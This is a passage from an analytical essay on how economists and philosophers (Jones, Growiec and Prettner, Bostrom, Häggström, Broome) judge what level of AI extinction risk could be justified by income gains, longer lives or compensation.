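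The 0.28 per cent cutoff is surprisingly far below Jones's figures, given that Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth than Jones does and a γ below 2, both of which should make their planner accept more risk. Most of the gap comes from the value they place on being alive. They give life zero value at what they call a minimum subsistence level of consumption, and their cutoffs imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year, on which nobody could live. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of present life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with six years of consumption in Jones's work. Using Jones's value of six years and leaving everything else unchanged raises the cutoff from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

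Growiec and Prettner are right that higher curvature makes the planner more cautious. But their very small cutoffs depend on valuing life far more highly than people's ordinary choices suggest, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation that only a tiny risk is acceptable.

### Comparing the cutoffs with estimates of the risk

The most widely quoted survey of AI researchers is Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of those surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

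More recent estimates also vary widely. Attendees at the Harvard event in the 2026 paper gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before it began, but they had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. As Growiec and Prettner note, forecasters on such a site risk no points by predicting survival, because nobody would be left to score them if they were wrong. A group of "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, gave 0.38 per cent.

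The table below compares some of these estimates with the cutoffs in Jones's second model when growth is 10 per cent and AI has no effect on death rates.

| Estimate of the risk | γ = 1.01 (cutoff 35.0%) | γ = 2 (cutoff 4.9%) | γ = 3 (cutoff 1.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | Build | Build | Build |
| Metaculus, about 3% | Build | Build | Do not build |
| AI researchers' median, 5% | Build | Do not build | Do not build |
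| AI researchers' mean, 16.2% | Build | Do not build | Do not build |

The mean is the right figure for someone who trusts the researchers about equally, because averaging over several possible values of p gives the same expected value as using their mean. The median would not reflect how alarmed the most alarmed researchers are.

Individual estimates differ even more than the surveys do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent and Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent, while Growiec and Prettner list their fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 per cent. The two papers give different figures for Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 20 per cent in one and about 50 per cent in the other. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.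 Growiec and Prettner add that Field's respondents fall into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many of these experts give no timeframe, and that some mean extinction while others include permanent disempowerment. The cutoff also applies to the risk of building the AI, whereas most published estimates include the chance that nobody builds it. In an example from Growiec and Prettner, transformative AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of taking over. Its goals then have a 50 per cent chance of being wrong at the start and the same chance of going wrong later. The overall probability of doom is 19 per cent, but it is 37.5 per cent if the AI arrives. They also show how someone might reach the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by assuming, among other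 things, that the AI has only a 20 per cent chance of arriving. On those assumptions, which are not the superforecasters' own, the risk from going ahead would be 1.9 per cent, right at the cutoff above which a planner with γ = 3 would refuse.

### Doubts about the method

Jones infers the value of a whole life from choices about small risks. A person who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death shows how they trade money against a small risk, but we can't tell directly from that choice what they would want in return for a 1 in 10 chance of death, or how much they would enjoy a thousand times their present income. Economists estimate these by assuming that the utility curve keeps the same shape at all higher incomes.

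The starting figure is uncertain too. In his 2025 slides, Jones lets the value of a life vary between $5 million and $15 million, so V could be from about 3 to 9. At γ = 2, the highest risk that unlimited income could justify would be about 25 per cent if V is 3 and 10 per cent if V is 9. The ceiling could therefore be nearly twice as high as the one in the first table.

The curvature parameter has a similar weakness. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. But in their model, the same number determines both how strongly people want to smooth their consumption over time and how they feel about human extinction. They admit that nobody knows whether these two attitudes are related, and they call applying this method to existential risk "uncharted territory".

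The models also set the value of death at 0. This doesn't affect how bad death is in the models, because that depends only on the gap between death and ordinary life, which V fixes. The problem is at low incomes. With γ = 2 and V = 6 for the average American, life in the models is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. A great many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living, so a curve fitted to average Americans can't be right for everyone the gamble would affect.

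Jones expects people with different incomes to disagree about the gamble. If γ = 2, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of up to 29 per cent for someone who consumes half the American average, but only 3 per cent for someone who consumes five times the average and so has less to gain. If the executives who make these decisions are already rich, the model implies that they should be among the most cautious people in the world, at least if they have the same γ as everyone else and value money only for what it buys.

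A catastrophe may also leave survivors. If disempowered people led lives half as good as present ones, the ceiling at γ = 2 would rise from 14.3 to 25 per cent. If their lives were as much worse than death as present lives are better than it, the ceiling would fall to 7.7 per cent. No single ceiling therefore applies to the probabilities from surveys that ask about extinction and disempowerment together.

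The first table covers only how good each year of a present person's life would be. Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and people disagree about whether that is an additional loss. Jones's second model includes future people but discounts their wellbeing. When he lowers the discount rate from 2 per cent a year to 0.55, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent at γ = 2 and from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent at γ = 3. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. AI could only get them there sooner, while extinction would eliminate an endless future.

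Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner would tolerate a higher immediate risk. Their results support this under log utility but not in their baseline case. When utility is bounded, a more patient planner tolerates less risk. At γ = 1.5 and 30 per cent growth, the cutoff for acceptable risk drops from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent when the discount rate falls from 3 to 0.2 per cent.

### Could any income be large enough?

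If utility is bounded, some risks are too high for any income to justify. At γ = 2 and V = 6, no rise in income, however large, justifies a 20 per cent chance of extinction. The co-founder in Tristan Harris's story, who would accelerate AI development at those odds, could reply that his γ is lower. Under log utility (γ = 1), an income about four and a half times its present level would be enough to justify the risk, but no increase would be enough if γ were above 1.67.

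This result gives critics of the AI companies a good answer to anyone who thinks that large enough forecast economic gains can justify any level of danger, but it is weaker than the claim that no economic gain could ever offset a risk of extinction. In the same model, a person with γ = 2 should accept a risk of up to 7.7 per cent to double their consumption permanently, and even Growiec and Prettner's most cautious planner would accept a one-off, immediate risk of 1 in a million. The models support the stronger claim only in Jones's limiting case, where nobody discounts the future and humanity would otherwise survive and grow richer forever.

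The ceiling also applies only to what money can buy now. Jones explains diminishing returns by saying that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they own. If AI also provided those years, it would give people more of what extinction takes away. When Jones assumes that AI halves death rates, his cutoffs rise to around 25 per cent or more.

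## Do longer lives and protection from other dangers change the answer?

Longer lives raise the cutoffs so much because they add more years, whereas extra income only improves each year, and that improvement has a limit if utility is bounded. At γ = 2 and V = 6, unlimited wealth makes a year of life one sixth more valuable than it is now, so the cutoff formula, 1 − B/S, gives 14.3 per cent. Doubling the lifespan doubles the value of the whole life, provided the later years are as good as the earlier ones, and gives a cutoff of 50 per cent.

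Extinction also takes away years of life, so the loss can be compared directly with the gain. Jones describes reductions in mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk. In his simpler model, a person's chance of survival depends only on the sum of the yearly risks from AI and from everything else. If ordinary causes kill 1 per cent of people a year, an AI that halved that rate but added a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of extinction would reduce each person's total yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

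The table below gives the cutoffs in Jones's second model, where the whole AI risk comes at once. Halving the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
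| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 and γ = 3, most of the cutoff now comes from longer lives. Jones's planner discounts the future by 2 per cent a year without AI and by 1.5 per cent when AI halves the death rate. A constant benefit of 1 a year is worth 50 at the first rate (1/0.02) and about 67 at the second (1/0.015), so the cutoff is 25 per cent even if incomes don't rise. That is above the AI researchers' mean estimate of 16.2 per cent. A planner who would refuse the gamble if AI only raised incomes would therefore accept it if AI also halved the death rate, even at γ = 3.

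The effect is larger still when the planner cares more about the future. When Jones lowers the discount rate without AI to 0.55 per cent, the cutoff for infinite consumption and halved mortality rises to about 91 per cent at both γ = 2 and γ = 3. Without the mortality gain, the same change lowers the cutoffs. Part of the increase comes from population growth, because people live longer while the birth rate stays the same. Jones therefore gives another example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. In that example, a planner would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent to double everyone's lifespan.

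These results depend on a pessimistic assumption. Jones lets incomes grow without AI but holds the death rate at 1 per cent forever. If ordinary medicine would eventually halve that rate anyway, AI would only bring the improvement forward. A planner who hardly discounts the future would not risk an endless future to get the improvement a century sooner, so the cutoff would fall towards zero, as it does for income.

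### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom considers a much larger gain in lifespan. He takes a person-affecting perspective, by which he means counting only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it.

Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, roughly the difference between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (just over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if:

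(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

If success gives people 1,400 more years of life instead of 40, developing AI raises their average remaining lifespan for any extinction risk p below 97 per cent. Even with a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction, they would have an average of 140 years left, because they would have a one in ten chance of living 1,400 years. If success brought only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the cutoff would be 33.3 per cent. The running example has the same cutoff because 60 is 1.5 times 40, just as 150 is 1.5 times 100.

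Bostrom's general formula also allows for better years. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after it. Launching is worthwhile if:

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

This is the same formula, 1 − B/S, because a person with a constant death rate m can expect to live 1/m more years. If life after success were also twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6 per cent with 1,400 years and 66.7 per cent with 60 years.

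The 97 per cent figure is based on valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, which represents people caring less about what happens later. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the cutoff falls to 44 per cent. Extending life forever would raise it only to 45 per cent, so the choice of 1,400 years, which some readers criticised as arbitrary, hardly matters at this discount rate.

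Bostrom then allows for diminishing returns to years of life, using the kind of utility curve economists use for income. Health economists' estimates suggest a curvature of about 0.26 for years, far below the values of 1 to 3 in the previous section. Doubling a person's remaining life then multiplies its value by about 1.67, so they would accept a risk of death of up to 40 per cent to double it, but not an even chance of double or nothing. Without discounting, they would still accept a risk of up to 93 per cent for 1,400 years, because utility rises without limit at this curvature. The estimates come from people with ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years extrapolates far beyond the data. Bostrom also tests a curve that levels off and gets broadly similar launch times, though it can imply considerably more caution when the potential gain is very large.

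Bostrom rejects the view that 70 years or so is a full life and that further years add little, because the drawbacks of old age, such as illness and loneliness, would not apply to people restored to youth. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but the patients were asked about only one year rather than a thousand.

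### Launching now or later

Few people who want to stop AI today insist that nobody should ever build it. A more realistic alternative is to wait until it is safer, and people who survive until the launch may still get the long lives.

Let d be the yearly death rate, p the risk of catastrophe if the launch is today, and p′ the risk if it is a year from now. With a launch today, a person's chance of reaching the success world is 1 − p. With a launch next year, the person must first survive the year, so the chance is (1 − d)(1 − p′). Waiting is better if:

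(1 − d)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

This rearranges to p − p′ > d(1 − p′). Since p changes little in a year, the rule is approximately:

**Wait as long as the yearly fall in p is greater than d × (1 − p).**

Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years of life implies an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent. If the risk p is 20 per cent, waiting is better than launching now as long as each year of safety work reduces the risk by more than 2 percentage points. That threshold is the death rate multiplied by 1 − p, because people who die while waiting lose the long life only if the launch would have succeeded.

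Bostrom calculates the best delay when safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. At 10 per cent a year, for example, a 20 per cent risk falls to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two. The table gives some of his results without discounting.

| Yearly safety progress | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
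| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is short when safety work progresses quickly, because most of the work is soon done. If safety work makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and the choice is again between launching now and never launching. Launching immediately is then the better option even at a 95 per cent risk. The longest delays come when the risk is high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

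The next table keeps progress at 10 per cent a year and adds Bostrom's other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding life twice as good after success | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
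| Adding diminishing returns | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A better life after success makes people more impatient to launch, but only up to a point. Bostrom proves that even an infinitely good future would not always justify launching immediately. With 10 per cent progress and a 3 per cent discount rate, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 34 per cent, however good the future would be. A better future makes success more important, which is also a reason not to endanger it by rushing. Someone who thinks the benefits of AI are limitless therefore still has to explain why people should not wait for them.

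### How fast are people dying?

The delays depend heavily on the death rate, and Bostrom's annual rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for the next few years. He writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the eight billion people alive. His constant rate would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. It gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many deaths in the early years. Most people alive now are young or middle-aged, so their risk of death will stay low for some time before it rises.

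In Bostrom's model without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. With 10 per cent yearly progress, this is about 19 per cent if 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but only about 6 per cent if 0.8 per cent do. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, the best delay rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive would age and die at a higher rate during the wait. Even so, correcting the death rate matters more than any refinement in the last table.

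Individuals also face very different death rates. The table below applies the simple rule at p = 20 per cent.

| Person | Yearly chance of death | Waiting pays if p falls each year by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.06 percentage points |
| Average person alive today | 0.8% | 0.6 percentage points |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 2 percentage points |
| Someone seriously ill | 10% | 8 percentage points |

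A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide. They would benefit only decades later, when they would otherwise start to age, so they lose very little by waiting. A seriously ill person may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor generally have less to lose and more to gain. But an earlier launch would expose the young to a risk that they would do better to postpone for their own sakes.

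### What the delay rule leaves out

The rule compares launching now with launching in one year, so it could reject a five-year project that achieves little at first but makes AI much safer at the end. It also leaves out discounting, the quality of life before and after launch, the year people live while they wait, and people not yet born.

Safety progress may also be uneven. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests that researchers repeat as they make the system safer. The best plan then has no fixed launch date. Developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps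 failing, which helps only if they are willing to act on a bad result.

All of this assumes that somebody controls the launch date. Bostrom points out that nobody does, and that trying to impose a pause could move the work to less careful developers or into secret military projects. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He concludes that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

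Medicine could also improve during the wait. Suppose people became confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. Bostrom says it might then make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to survive until the launch. Critics of the paper objected that he calculates what such a breakthrough would do without estimating how likely it is. In reply to a separate comment, Bostrom wrote that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay but has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considered another reason to pause late in development instead of now.

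### Protection from other catastrophes

AI might also prevent deaths from other disasters. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. This gain differs in kind from a higher income because it gives the rest of their lives to people who would otherwise have died.

Let r₀ be the chance that something other than this AI causes extinction if nobody builds it, and r₁ the chance that something else does so after a successful launch. Humanity's chance of survival is 1 − r₀ without the AI and (1 − p)(1 − r₁) with it. Building the AI makes survival more likely only if:

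p < (r₀ − r₁) / (1 − r₁)

If AI would reduce the other risks from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the cutoff is 0.04/0.99, or 4.0 per cent. At a p of 3 per cent, building it would raise humanity's chance of survival from 95 per cent to about 96 per cent. There would be a 3.9 per cent chance that AI saved a world that another disaster would have destroyed, and a 2.9 per cent chance that it destroyed a world that would otherwise have survived.

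For anyone who cares only about humanity's survival, the cutoff cannot be higher than r₀, because AI cannot remove more risk than would exist without it. In the Metaculus forecasts in the previous section, causes other than AI account for about 2 percentage points of the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Even if AI eliminated all of that risk, it would reduce the overall danger only if its own risk were below 2 per cent, and the forecasters put it at about 3 per cent.

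Over a longer period, the comparison looks better for AI. A risk of 2 per cent by 2100 is about 0.03 per cent a year, which would add up to roughly 24 per cent over a thousand years if the annual risk stayed constant. Bostrom expects the annual risk to rise as people invent other powerful technologies. If the only choice were to build AI today or never build it, it might be worth taking a large risk today to end a small one that would otherwise continue forever.

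But people can also build the AI later, and the delay rule applies here too, with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes replacing the death rate. If that risk is 0.03 per cent a year and p is 20 per cent, waiting improves humanity's chance of survival as long as p falls by more than about 0.02 percentage points a year, around a hundredth of the 2 points in Bostrom's model. A person is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to die out from other causes, so someone who wants humanity to survive can justify waiting far longer than someone who wants to survive personally.

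AI might raise the other risks before it lowers them. Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or increase the danger of a major war. If so, the 0.03 per cent figure would understate the danger of pausing at that point. But when he doubles the ordinary death rate during the final pause, the best delay becomes only modestly shorter.

### Whose interests count?

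Häggström agrees that a well-designed superintelligence would offer excellent prospects for extending life. He mainly objects that Bostrom counts only people already alive, which is surprising from a philosopher who helped make the far future a central concern in ethics. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving other perspectives for later work, but Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which Bostrom can promote the bold claim that humanity should move quickly towards superintelligence and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that this would follow if only existing people mattered.

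This is partly fair. The paper's title refers to "existing people", and its conclusion disclaims any particular policy. But Bostrom also offers a practical slogan and writes, without repeating the condition, that surgery is the appropriate comparison. In the copy on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the copy he posted for discussion, this only "becomes plausible".

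In the discussion that followed, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated and more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. His earlier papers did the same for the opposite view, which gives full weight to future generations. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. A critic replied that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to whether there are any. Even a small concern for future people can change the result when all of them are at stake.

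Häggström also notes that existing people may care what happens after they die. Bostrom's paper covers concern for others, but only among people now alive. He argues that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and that these preferences roughly cancel out. As Häggström points out, his own concern for future generations doesn't appear in the calculation.

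Häggström also doubts that people's real preferences resemble Bostrom's model. A defender of the model could reply that people who wouldn't take a large risk to get a very long life are confused about what they want. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject paternalism in every case, but he rejects imposing a 95 per cent chance that everyone is killed in order to give people longer lives.

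To test how much concern for the future matters, one commenter suggested supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In Bostrom's model without discounting, with an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, purely self-interested people should launch after 8 months, at a risk of nearly 19 per cent. If they would accept a life expectancy 10 per cent below that optimum, they could wait almost 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent. Bostrom's model assumes a high death rate, so waiting that long would probably reduce life expectancy by less than 10 per cent.

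## Can payment for a risk of death compensate for the death?

A developer might say that large enough gains from AI compensate people for the danger. This is a stronger claim than saying the gamble is worth taking, because compensation has to restore a harmed person to the baseline. Yet governments approve tunnels, roads and power stations that will probably kill somebody, and economists often justify them on the grounds that people will accept a payment for a small risk of death. If that reasoning works for a tunnel, it might also work for AI.

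### How economists price a risk of death

Economists doing cost-benefit analysis traditionally judge a project by the compensation test. Everyone who would lose names the smallest payment that would make up for the loss, and everyone who would gain names the most they would pay for the benefit. Suppose a new road is worth £3 million to commuters and costs nearby householders £2 million in lost peace and quiet. The commuters could pay the householders £2 million and still be £1 million better off, so the road passes. Linnerooth (1982) points out in *Murdering Statistical Lives* that, in the usual version of the test, the winners only have to be able to pay the losers and don't have to actually pay them.

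If the road will also kill people, economists can include those deaths in the test by using the value of a statistical life, as Jones did. Wolff, in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, quotes an example from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Valuing the prevention of a death at £1 million means that an average person thinks it worth about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The same value can be applied to a project that increases risk. If 100,000 people each accept £10 for an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the total compensation for the one expected death is £1 million.

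The regulator adds that this figure is not the appropriate compensation for the loss of a real person's life. The reason is that the money is spread across everyone exposed to the risk. If one person dies, that person has received only £10, while the other 99,999 have received the rest of the £1 million for a danger that never harmed them.

The price also applies only to small risks. Wolff imagines a game of Russian roulette in which the gun can have any number of chambers. Someone might play for £1 if the gun had two million chambers but refuse to play for £1 million if it had two, although the payment and the risk would both be a million times greater. He doubts that this would be irrational.

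The table shows how quickly the price of accepting a risk of death rises as the risk grows. It uses Jones's value for a year of life, six times yearly consumption, and assumes consumption of $40,000 a year and a curvature (γ) of 2. The payment is yearly and lasts for life, so only survivors collect it.

| Risk of death | Yearly payment if the price rose in proportion to the risk | Yearly payment a person would need |
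|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,600 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $18,500 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $80,000 |
| 14% | $33,600 | $1.7 million |
| 15% | $36,000 | No amount is enough |

The payment rises faster than the risk because extra money does less and less good, and because a person in greater danger is less likely to live to spend it. At some level of risk short of certain death, no payment is enough. Linnerooth, following the economist Michael Jones-Lee, calls this level the maximum acceptable risk. In the table it is one in seven, the same ceiling as for unlimited income. Multiplying up the price of a tiny risk to set the payment for a 10 per cent risk from AI would give people less than a third of what they need.

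### Broome's objection

In *Trying to value a life*, John Broome (1978) argues that the method fails even when the risks are small. He assumes, for simplicity, that the victim of a project dies immediately and cannot leave money to anyone. No finite sum could compensate that person, because the dead have no use for money. A compensation test would therefore reject any project that killed someone, however much good it did. Broome thinks that cannot be right, since a project might spare millions of people great suffering at the cost of one life.

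He credits the economist E. J. Mishan with the solution most economists adopted. Government projects rarely kill people who can be identified in advance. They usually make death slightly more likely for many people, each of whom will accept a modest payment for the extra risk. Mishan counted those payments as the cost of the project, instead of the infinite sum that the person who died would have demanded.

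To show what is wrong with this, Broome imagines a government that wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease. The disease kills anyone who goes untreated, only a government laboratory can diagnose it, and some test results are due tomorrow. Today everyone has only a small chance of being a victim, so the government can buy their acceptance of the closure cheaply. Tomorrow the victims would refuse any sum. If a computer has already printed the names and sealed them in a box, the closure can go ahead only if the box stays shut. Even if officials had read the names, they could still buy everyone's acceptance at the low price by keeping quiet. The same people die in every case, and the price is low only because the victims don't know they are victims. Broome thinks it unfair for a government to take advantage of that.

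In one of his other cases, the method ranks a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person, because only the known person demands an infinite sum. In another, if people ignore a risk as small as 1 in 10 million, a country of 50 million could kill five of its citizens at random and record no cost.

Mishan defended his approach by saying that economists treat each person as the best judge of their own interests, even if some people misjudge the odds. Broome replies that even people who know the odds perfectly don't know whether they are going to die. It is in the victims' interest to refuse every offer, and they accept only because they don't know they will be the ones who die. The government can't identify them either, but it does know that somebody will die whom no payment could compensate. The payments therefore can't ensure that nobody ends up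 worse off, which was their purpose. Broome concludes that projects should be valued ex post, by what actually happens to people.

### The economists' replies

In 1979 the journal that had published Broome's paper printed critical comments by James Buchanan and Roger Faith, by Jones-Lee and by Alan Williams, along with Broome's response. Buchanan and Faith argued that the only test of whether one project is better than another for everybody is whether everyone affected agrees to it. Usher (1985) quotes this argument in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector* and sides with Buchanan and Faith against Broome. On their view, a project passes the test if the people affected understand the odds and accept the payment.

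Linnerooth reports a view from health economics that people should be asked whether a kidney dialysis centre is worth its cost before anyone knows who will need it. People who know only the odds have no reason to favour themselves over their neighbours, so the ignorance that Broome considers unfair may make their answers more impartial. This is a good defence of a decision made when nobody could know who would die, but a poor one of officials who knew and did not tell anyone.

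Jones-Lee (1979), in *Trying to value a life*, a reply to Broome's paper of the same title, disputed the assumption that money is worthless to someone about to die. People with dependants care about what they leave behind, and he complained that the paradox relied on "purely selfish individuals" in extreme cases. Linnerooth agrees about the dependants but doubts that most people want to leave money as much as they want to live. Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, gives the example of someone who consumes $25,000 and whose choices about small risks imply a value of life of $5 million. This person would need an extra $67.5 million for their heirs to be indifferent between living and dying. The sum depends on Feldman's choice of figures, but it is finite, as Jones-Lee's argument requires. Human extinction would leave no heirs, however, so money would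 be worthless to those about to die, as Broome had to assume for a tunnel or a road.

Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, blame the practice of adding up sums of money. To illustrate their model, suppose two people each have £100, no use for money after death and no other risk of dying. A project would give each of them £40 and a 25 per cent risk of death. Each would need £33 to accept that risk, since a 75 per cent chance of having £133 is worth the same as a certain £100, so the project passes the benefit-cost test. Now suppose they learn that one of them faces a 50 per cent risk and the other faces none. The person in danger needs £100 and the other needs nothing. The project provides only £80 in total, so it fails.

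But their average expected wellbeing, which this model measures in pounds, is 105 with the project and 100 without it, whether or not they know who is in danger. Knowing this changes only the cash total, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. On this diagnosis, the mistake is treating a pound as equally valuable to everyone.

Broome's later view is similar. *How to value a person's life* (Broome 2022) argues that the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability. Fairness aside, exposing 10,000 people to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is as bad as exposing one person to certain death. The payments people demand aren't proportional to probability, so money doesn't measure the badness of risks consistently. Broome thinks economists started pricing risks instead of deaths to rescue a test they should have abandoned. Tibor Scitovsky had already shown in 1941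 that the test can rank one option both above and below another. *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Broome 2024) similarly criticizes the US Environmental Protection Agency for valuing lives by what people are willing to pay for them when it estimates the harm from carbon emissions.

His position has softened in one respect. In 1978 he called it quite wrong to derive the value of a life from people's attitudes to risk. By 2022 he accepted that what people would pay "provides useful information", as long as economists adjust for how much money is worth to each person.

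### Does the objection apply to AI?

In Broome's cases, the government knows that somebody will die. Road planning comes close to this. Wolff's example is British roads, where about 3,500 people had been dying each year. Nobody could name the next year's victims, but there would very probably be between 3,000 and 4,000 of them. Deaths from smaller projects are less predictable. If 100,000 people each run an independent 1 in 100,000 risk, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them dies.

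The risk of extinction from AI is at the other extreme. With the running example's 10 per cent risk and a world population of eight billion, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, but the actual number would be either zero or eight billion. Mishan (1985), in *Consistency in the Valuation of Life*, notes that a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 could mean that the number of deaths varies from year to year, that it is fixed in advance, or that one whole community in every thousand is destroyed. He expects that people would not regard these as equivalent, so a price based on ordinary accidents may not apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone at once.

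Suppose Broome's sealed box instead contained a slip of paper stating whether AI built now would prove safe or catastrophic. A government that opens Broome's original box always finds the name of someone who then refuses any payment, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the AI slip says "safe", in which case nobody will need compensation. A government that went ahead with AI without looking would therefore not know whether it was creating a victim whom no payment could satisfy. The developers don't know what the slip says either, so they aren't exploiting other people's ignorance as Broome's officials are.

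That defence depends on the developers having no way to find out more. If they could open the box before deciding, they would build only when the slip read "safe", and the expected value would rise from 135 to 145 (0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 100). Real safety tests are less reliable than the slip, but a company that hid alarming results would be acting like the officials who had read the names. A company that refused to run a useful test would be acting like developers who could open the box but didn't because they preferred not to know.

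The other part of Broome's argument applies in full, because no payment could restore the victims of a catastrophe to the baseline. They would never receive a dividend paid only if catastrophe is avoided, whereas under Mishan's method the victim of a road project could at least receive the £10.

Buchanan and Faith's reply doesn't help the developers much, because it justifies a project by the agreement of everyone affected, which AI companies have not obtained. Anyone whose maximum acceptable risk was below the actual risk could block the project, whatever payment was offered. Few large projects could meet this standard, as Häggström observed about individual vetoes, but a developer who rejects it for that reason can't also rely on it to show that people have been compensated.

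### Hazard pay

Workers in dangerous jobs often earn more than they would in safer ones. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Rethinking the Value of Life*, economists typically use this extra pay to estimate the value of a statistical life. Wolff cites a list of such studies with estimates from $0.7 million to $16.3 million, in 1997 dollars. People also take risks for reasons of their own. Feldman remarks that climbers who pay $60,000 to attempt Everest, at what he took to be a 20 per cent risk of death, appear to value their lives at minus $300,000.

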